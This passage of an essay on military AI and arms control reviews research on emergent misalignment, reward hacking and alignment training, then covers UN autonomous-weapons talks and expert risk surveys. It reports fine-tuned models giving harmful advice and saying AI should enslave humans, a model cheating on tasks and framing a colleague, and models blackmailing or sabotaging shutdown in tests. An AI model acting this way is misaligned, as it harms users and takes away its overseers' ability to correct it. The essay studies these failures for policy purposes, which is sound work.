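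The other method is to adapt a general language model, which has already learned from a vast amount of text. The usual technique is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task, often only a few thousand. The adapted model has a narrow job but keeps most of its original abilities.

Armed forces have practical reasons to adapt general models, because much staff work consists of reading and writing and few armies have enough text to train a language model from scratch. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, conclude that the ability to summarise and generate text suits many military uses directly, and they examine how an army could build such tools with Microsoft's commercial cloud services. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes how US Army analysts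 used a small open model to summarise documents on classified networks during a large exercise. The model often did well but struggled with Army jargon and descriptions of equipment, so the analysts turned to fine-tuning. Claude has also been used with the Maven targeting system, but these few examples do not show how common it is for armed forces to use general models.

### The insecure-code experiment

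In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task had changed its behaviour well outside that task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and later work on it. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security flaw that the answer did not mention.

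The model learned the task and wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked it eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or how to make money quickly. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model told a bored user to look for expired medicines to take, suggested a hitman to someone tired of their husband, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They compared several versions of the model:

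| Extra training given to GPT-4o | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% harmful answers |
| Insecure code that the user had not asked for | 20% harmful answers |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Complies with harmful requests, but no similar effect |

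The rate rose to about 50 per cent in the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. It was a few per cent in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The format of the question also affected the answers. When the researchers asked for answers as Python code, harmful answers became more common in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. In another test, they fine-tuned GPT-4o to continue number sequences written by a model instructed to be "evil". This model gave the most harmful answers when a question was laid out like its training examples. An army that tests a model in ordinary conversation could therefore miss faults that appear when the model fills in a standard military form.

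### Why a stated purpose matters to armed forces

Military training data contains a lot of material that would look malicious elsewhere. For example, a model that helps a cyber unit has to learn to write attacks. The closest of these experiments to military use is the control in which the user asks for insecure code, because a military assistant would also write an attack at its user's request. In the main experiment, the assistant harmed the person it was supposed to help without telling them.

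Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters more than their content. If they are right, a defence ministry could reduce the risk cheaply by keeping the request, the target and the legal authority in each training example, instead of training on bare records of past intrusions. The model trained to comply with harmful requests is also relevant, because an army might accept a model that obeys violent orders as long as it does not start giving the army's own soldiers harmful advice.

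But a teacher who asks for flawed code harms nobody, so the control does not show whether a model trained on thousands of requests to kill people in military strikes would stay as well behaved.

The control may also have hidden part of the effect. Developers sometimes use a similar technique, called inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites research in which this technique hid emergent misalignment on general tests, but the misalignment still appeared on prompts that resembled the training. A cyber model could therefore pass general tests and still misbehave in use, where every prompt resembles its training.

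### What changes inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with bad advice instead of bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers led to broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. They also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers without showing it any examples of them.

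To find the cause, they then used a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, each a pattern that tends to appear with certain kinds of text. They compared these features before and after fine-tuning. One that grew stronger also appears when the model reads the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

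Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whatever makes those answers more likely. A villain would give bad answers in every field, so strengthening the villain fits the training examples but also changes how the model answers everything else. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

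The explanation is not settled. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. That cannot be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues found the effect in a version of Qwen that had never received such training, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o that had not learned to refuse harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so nobody can yet choose between them.

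The effect also occurs in smaller models. Wang and colleagues describe a replication by Turner and others in which models with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single powerful chip, gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time and coherent answers 99 per cent of the time. Armies that want a model on a classified network or in a vehicle are likely to choose one of about this size.

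### Learning to cheat

A military model might learn bad behaviour from its rewards even if it never sees a malicious example. If developers reward a planning model for its score in a simulator, it may exploit a flaw in the simulator instead of finding a good plan, which AI researchers call reward hacking. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during the company's own training then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

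Britain's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and left flaws in the programming tasks that allowed cheating. In most runs where the researchers told the models about the flaws, the models cheated, even though the instructions asked them not to. Wider misalignment was much less consistent, and averaged 6.4 per cent across six tests in the worst of these runs.

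The highest rates came from models that had learned about the flaws from invented articles and blog posts. One copy of the smallest Olmo model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials in one test, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 per cent of Betley and colleagues' questions. The largest GPT-OSS model barely changed in the main runs, and its misalignment fell in another set of runs.

Cheating therefore does not reliably make a model hostile to people in general, but it can lead to serious misconduct in particular situations. The cyber incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. After them, Anthropic listed "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" among its models' faults.

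### Remedies and their limits

Some remedies seem to need little data. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misaligned answers almost disappeared. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned. But that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so its general behaviour had improved more than its behaviour in the original task.

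Removing bad examples before training also helps. In the same study, mild misalignment appeared when 75 per cent of the programming examples were insecure, or when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong. The toxic persona feature was already stronger at 5 per cent, when ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. A defence ministry with access to a model's internal activity could use this feature as an early warning, but one that rents a closed model would have to rely on its supplier to check.

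Later work suggests that the quick cure is less reliable than it looked. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the model seemed to recover after 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misbehave again. They conclude that both the misalignment and the cure depend heavily on superficial features of the data.

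The research that *Knowingly Wrong* cites also found that diluting the bad data or adding harmless training afterwards could hide the problem without removing it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 20 per cent of the time when it fills in a targeting form, and never otherwise. If one test question in 100 uses the form, 0.2 per cent of all answers will be harmful. A tester who collects 400 answers has a 45 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answers (0.998⁴⁰⁰), and one who asks only the eight standard questions will never see one.

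Domingues and colleagues criticise these tests more broadly. Many studies use fewer than ten questions, and the largest use about fifty. The results also change with the model that scores the answers, and low scores can come from lost ability rather than bad intent. Their own test has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, from deception to dangerous advice. Across eight open models and thirteen sets of training data, they found that models with almost the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. But they found almost no effect in models trained on good answers to the same questions, which suggests the bad answers do cause the change.

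The effect also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which answers would go wrong. If this works for military data, an army could look for weak points in a model before fine-tuning it.

### When good training does not spread

Training can also spread too little. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in invented dilemmas, such as one in which an AI can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and then averaged its misbehaviour over three tests:

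| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI explains its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with such explanations | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

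Training on cases like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. The model that did best in the audit was trained on advice about ethical dilemmas, which resembled the tests much less. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn the reasons for good behaviour as well as see examples of it.

This is compatible with the insecure-code results, where training also spread further when the answers revealed something about the character or reasons behind them. But that is not a dependable rule. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The effect of training also depends on what a model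 has learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because they had first read different documents about how they should behave.

Because of this uncertainty, an army cannot assume that harmful habits will stay within the trained task or that restraint will extend beyond it. A targeting assistant trained to reject strikes on hospitals in a few thousand sample cases may still approve a strike on a clinic in a converted school. Two contractors could also apply the same training to different models and deliver systems that behave differently.

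### Which military systems are affected

These experiments concern adapted general models, including the language models that give advice in simulated crises. They do not apply to a drone's image recogniser, which has not learned about fictional villains it could imitate and cannot express views. It can fail badly, but through errors of recognition. The experiments are therefore no argument against leaving such systems open to competition.

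A brief search found no published experiment that fine-tunes a model on military tasks and then tests it for wider misalignment, though armed forces may have run such tests in secret. None of the studies tested a fielded military system. The Army analysts asked whether fine-tuning could give a model Army knowledge and how to check that it had, not whether its other behaviour had changed. Betley and colleagues also caution that their questions may not predict whether a model would cause harm in practice. For example, a model that says AI should rule the world would not necessarily sabotage a supply plan.

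These gaps could matter for a treaty that exempts AI by its purpose. A general model fine-tuned to plan supply convoys could qualify as an application for a specific task, even though it can still write code and give advice. A limit on computation would not prevent the fine-tuning. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. MIRI's draft would allow about 170,000 times as much further training on a model that predates the treaty. To keep the permitted race narrow, negotiators would have to define permitted systems by how developers built them and what they can output, as well as by their purpose.

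## Negotiations over limits on military AI

Any rules for the permitted race would need the consent of the governments competing in it. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, so there is a record of what they will accept. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons which cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

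### A draft loses some of its safeguards

Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 30 days of formal meetings on a draft text about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a LAWS as a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon still counts as a LAWS if a person chose the type of target beforehand.

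The draft prohibits the use of any such weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. For other such weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, armed forces should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also test the weapon in realistic conditions, be able to switch it off in time, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission.

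These rules would apparently cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode. They would not cover a Ukrainian drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen, or the Maven targeting system if an officer approves each strike. Full compliance would therefore not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. The draft also does not limit the number of weapons or provide for inspections.

American and Russian diplomats weakened the text on the last day of the final session, in September 2026, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a Washington Post investigation (Tan, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). They removed requirements that weapons behave predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review targets picked by AI before an attack. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

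China's state media have an obvious interest in telling this story, but Austria's delegate gave much the same account a week later. In a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed the elements still missing, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

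In the same transcript, Russia's delegate argues that existing law already applies fully to these weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. India warns against stigmatising new technology and points out that states face different threats. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies, and proposed that states voluntarily share how they follow it. These objections have some force, since the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But the law does not settle how much control a commander must keep over a machine that picks its own targets, which the deleted passages addressed.

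### The November conference

Support for binding rules grew during 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 of the convention's 128 members as ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising a Guardian report. By November, the coalition's broader count of states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument had reached 98.

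The convention's review conference opened on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International, describes its last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

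The experts will therefore work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Tegmark, whose plan would leave states free to build military AI tools, also complained that states were content to keep talking "while these weapons enable atrocities", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

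The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatise them, but it would mainly bind countries that are not leading the race.

Voluntary rules have not done much better. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a series of summits on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding document in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed a non-binding text. The United States, which has opposed binding rules in favour of voluntary ones, refused, as did China, Russia and Israel.

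### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers have found it easier to promise human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use these weapons. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI, in Geneva, which ended without a joint statement. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

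The promise was easy to make, because few leaders want to give that decision to a machine. It is also the kind of simple limit that Schelling thought could last. But neither side can check whether the other keeps it, and the Lima wording covers only the decision. A president could make that decision personally based on a false warning from an AI system. The 2022 wording is better in this respect because it also covers the information that reaches the leader.

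American and Chinese policy on AI in general moved further apart after Lima. In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan to win the AI race, and China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

A company that makes military AI can also set limits on its use. Anthropic refused to license its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, at least until the models could reliably avoid attacking civilians and friendly soldiers. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with military contractors. The Pentagon also gave the armed forces six months to remove Anthropic's models. Hiebert cites press reports that American forces used one of them, Claude, hours later in their attack on Iran.

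OpenAI agreed a replacement deal the same day. Its head of national security said that its models would run only in the cloud and so could not be built into weapons, because an autonomous weapon has to run its software on board. This restriction would prevent the models from controlling a drone that has lost its radio link to jamming, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for people or machines elsewhere to attack. In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon planned to use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to destroying it.

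Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, issued under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary and concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, not the legality of autonomous weapons.

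Anthropic knew what its contract allowed, whereas a foreign inspector would have to find out what an army was doing. But the Pentagon found another supplier within a day. A company's refusal can delay a military use or make it more expensive, but it cannot replace a law that binds every supplier.

### When limits on weapons hold

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth studied attempts to limit weapons since ancient times. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they conclude that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horror, which includes the danger that it will destabilise a crisis. A workable limit needs a clear line that armed forces can keep to in wartime and a way to verify that they do. It also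 helps if few countries need to agree.

The ban on blinding lasers meets most of these conditions. It is narrow, it concerns an injury that people find especially cruel, and it still lets armies dazzle an enemy temporarily. Limits on submarine warfare in the early twentieth century failed because crews could not follow them without endangering their own boats. Military value matters most, but it does not always decide the outcome. Chemical weapons are useful, if only because they force the enemy to fight in gas masks, yet most states have given them up.

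Applied to the choice between the two races, the criteria give roughly this picture:

| Criterion | Autonomous drones | Cyber tools | The most capable general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | High, and visible in Ukraine | High, and useful for spying in peacetime | Potentially the highest, but much lower if nobody can control it |
| Perceived horror | High for drones that hunt people, low for those that shoot down other drones | Low | High among people who expect loss of control |
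| Clear line | Hard to draw, since software separates following a target from choosing one | Hard to draw, since spying can look like preparing an attack | Easy to write as a limit on computation, but soon out of date |
| Verification | Very hard, since an update can change what a drone does | Almost impossible | Hard, but large data centres are visible and use specialised chips |
| Countries needed | Dozens | Dozens, and criminals would ignore it | Few, while few can make the best chips |

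General AI is easier to limit in practice than drones or cyber tools, though it may be the hardest of the three to give up. This partly supports redirection, because rules for drones and cyber tools may fail even if negotiators try hard. For the same reason, supporters of redirection should not count on adding strong rules for the permitted military race later.

Some limits on drones look more promising. For instance, a ban on drones that hunt people would still let armies automate their defences against missiles and other drones.

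### Would China cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and the physicist Michael Hochberg oppose any AI arms control treaty. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies break it. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone down because it is behind in the best models and chips. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing attack. They would rather the United States deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud services, and develop AI as fast as possible.

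They have some support from history. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and secretly built a huge programme. But China has not behaved as if it wanted to sign everything. In 2024 it declined to endorse the Seoul document, which the United States endorsed, although the text had no penalties and a country planning to cheat would have risked nothing by doing so. In September 2026 its delegate in Geneva asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

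Dodge and Hochberg's recommendation also weakens their claim about verification, because an agency that can deny China chips can also help to count them. They cite estimates that Western control over key inputs would take five to ten years to fall by half. But the controls leak. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through the cloud. Any inspection scheme would have to deal with the same smuggling.

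Cheating on a drone treaty would give a state better drones, but it would not risk the state's own survival as secretly building superintelligence would. Dodge and Hochberg mention tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 runs out of 100, and in 7 out of 100 when testers told it to allow the shutdown. They suggest that such systems are developing "a mind of their own", but do not count this danger among the drawbacks of going faster. Their argument is therefore stronger against a treaty on military AI than against one on superintelligence, unless Beijing believes it can control what it builds.

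### Smaller safeguards

Rivals could still agree on limited measures that don't restrict their arsenals. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), for example, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. Their model is a 1972 agreement under which the American and Soviet navies promised not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships and met every year to discuss close encounters. A version for drones could set a minimum distance between them and specify what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. An enemy who knew these rules could exploit them, for example by flying close enough to a patrol to force it back. The parties might therefore want to limit the rules to peacetime.

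Encounters with drones have not always been more dangerous than those with crewed aircraft. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved air strikes and then cancelled them, saying that 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But he had hours to decide, and a clash between two automated systems would not leave a president that much time.

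An automatic pause would provide some of that time. In the earlier example of two border forces that each launch twice as many drones as they see, a false alarm led to 2,046 launches in 90 seconds. If each system had to stop after 50 drones until an officer renewed its permission, the total would fall to 100. If only A adopted the limit, A would launch 50 and B would launch 100, and the exchange would still stop because B would have nothing new to answer. A state can therefore reduce the risk of flash escalation without a treaty, though in this case it would face twice as many drones as it had launched. The GGE's December 2025 draft included a similar limit, on the number of attacks a weapon can make autonomously.

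Hotlines would help officials explain a malfunction once they had traced it. Common testing standards would give each side more confidence that the other's weapons work as intended, and governments could share methods without revealing results. Governments also have a selfish reason to test, since a faulty weapon may kill their own soldiers. But tests cannot show how two secret systems will react to each other, so testing would complement a pause rather than replace it.

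Technical specialists would have to design much of this. The June 2026 position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI researchers should prioritize military AI, while Scher and colleagues would prioritize superintelligence. Some of the work, such as checking what software a chip is running, would serve both aims.

### Limits on general AI

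Proposals to restrain general AI came in quick succession in late 2026. On 29 September, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures check how companies work but do not limit what they may build.

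Three more announcements came on 30 November. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected days later that the measure was easy to game. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to pursue the agreement as president of the G20 in 2027.

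Diplomats have made more progress on autonomous weapons than on general AI. They have an agreed description of the weapons, a set of non-binding principles and a deadline. Governments are not publicly negotiating any comparable text on general AI, and MIRI's draft remains a private proposal. But the countries that matter most to the weapons talks have resisted binding rules for years, while restraint on general AI could begin with a few companies that already say they want it. Those companies also compete with each other, and Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon shows that a rival can quickly replace a company that holds back.

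The narrowest limits, such as human control of nuclear decisions and rules for encounters between drones, are probably the easiest to agree on. A binding limit on superintelligence would require governments to accept far more intrusion. MIRI's draft would have American and Chinese inspectors examine each other's code, yet in September the United States would not accept a sentence requiring a person to review a target chosen by AI. Governments might accept such intrusion to prevent a disaster that threatened them too, but only if they believed the threat was real.

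## Expert estimates and a worked comparison of the two risks

Whether governments would accept foreign inspectors in their laboratories depends partly on how likely they think a disaster is. Nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened, so the available figures are judgements from surveys and forecasting contests. Most concern AI or nuclear war in general, and very few concern narrow military AI.

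### The largest survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. More than a third of respondents put it at 10 per cent or higher, although 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

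Each respondent also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| Cause named in the question | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | Not stated | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | Not stated | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. In the second row, people who got the narrower question gave higher answers than those who got the broader one, as a different group had in 2022. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely to cause it than all of them together. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

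In another part of the survey, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Of these, 73 per cent said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) rank the scenarios by how many respondents were extremely concerned. Authoritarian control came third, a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh, and AI with the wrong goals gradually taking over decisions from people came tenth.

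A critic of redirection could cite this ranking, since redirection leaves states free to compete in surveillance. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their question cannot separate concern about how likely a scenario is from concern about how bad it would be. Many respondents may have rated authoritarian control highly because it is already happening. The survey also provides little evidence about war between states, the other main danger of the permitted race, because none of its eleven scenarios was such a war.

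### Wording and selection

Small changes in how a question is asked can greatly change the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked experts when machines would outperform people at every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this 69-year gap as a warning about expert surveys in general. In another study that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of unlikely events.

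Survey results also differ when the questions are open-ended. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let researchers name their own main worry. Only 3 per cent named a threat to human existence from out-of-control AI, while 11 per cent named malicious use. These results are consistent with Grace's, because a person can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about something more likely.

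Reports can also misstate survey answers. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about a standing panel of AI experts, includes a correction to a widely noticed figure. The experts had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, but an earlier version of the report presented this as a 23 per cent chance of the scenario itself.

Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Highly cited authors were less likely to respond, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows that those who did held similar views to respondents as a whole. Of all respondents, 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 56 per cent of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48 per cent of those with twenty years in their field.

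Selection matters much more when people come because the subject interests them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the first extinction question. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' mean. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced a great deal since the researchers answered.

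Some researchers object to surveying experts about these risks. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who regretted taking part, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited speculation without specifying how AI would cause harm. Katja Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider the risk a concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, so expertise in building AI does not imply expertise in its dangers. In Grace's survey, people who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, but they may have thought more about them because they were already worried.

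### Forecasts of AI and nuclear catastrophe

A forecasting tournament in 2022 allows a more direct comparison, because it asked about AI and nuclear weapons in the same terms. Ezra Karger and colleagues describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants included experts and 88 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the median estimates for the period to 2100:

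| Event | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe, and the experts thought the opposite, but both groups expected an AI catastrophe to be much harder to survive. Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures suggests that 18 to 25 per cent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2 to 7 per cent of nuclear ones. These percentages are rough because they are ratios of medians, but they give some support to Scher and colleagues' view that humanity could probably survive the other disasters.

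The philosopher Toby Ord ranked the risks similarly in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity's future within a century, and unaligned AI about a 1 in 10 chance. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) repeats his figure for nuclear war.

All the nuclear figures cover every route to nuclear war. To judge redirection, a government would need to know how much a race in narrow military AI adds to the risk, and no one seems to have published a forecast of that.

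### Newer estimates and the forecasters' record

Some recent estimates are much higher. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. These are individual opinions, and journalists are more likely to repeat startling numbers.

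A much less useful survey, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), put Grace's question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, including coverage of these surveys, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

Two studies from 2026 are more relevant to the permitted race. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose from a list of 24 the three kinds of AI harm that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, and the centralisation of power ranked second, at 23.5 per cent. Both figures are about twice the 12.5 per cent that random choices would have produced, but no risk was chosen by a majority.

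The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts about the world's largest economies, two of which are now authoritarian. The experts saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without assuming rapid progress, they expected the number of authoritarian economies to stay about the same. If they are right, slowing general AI could also protect democracies. A comparison of war and loss of control leaves out this benefit of redirection.

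Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance, and experts about a 9 per cent chance, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached it in July 2025.

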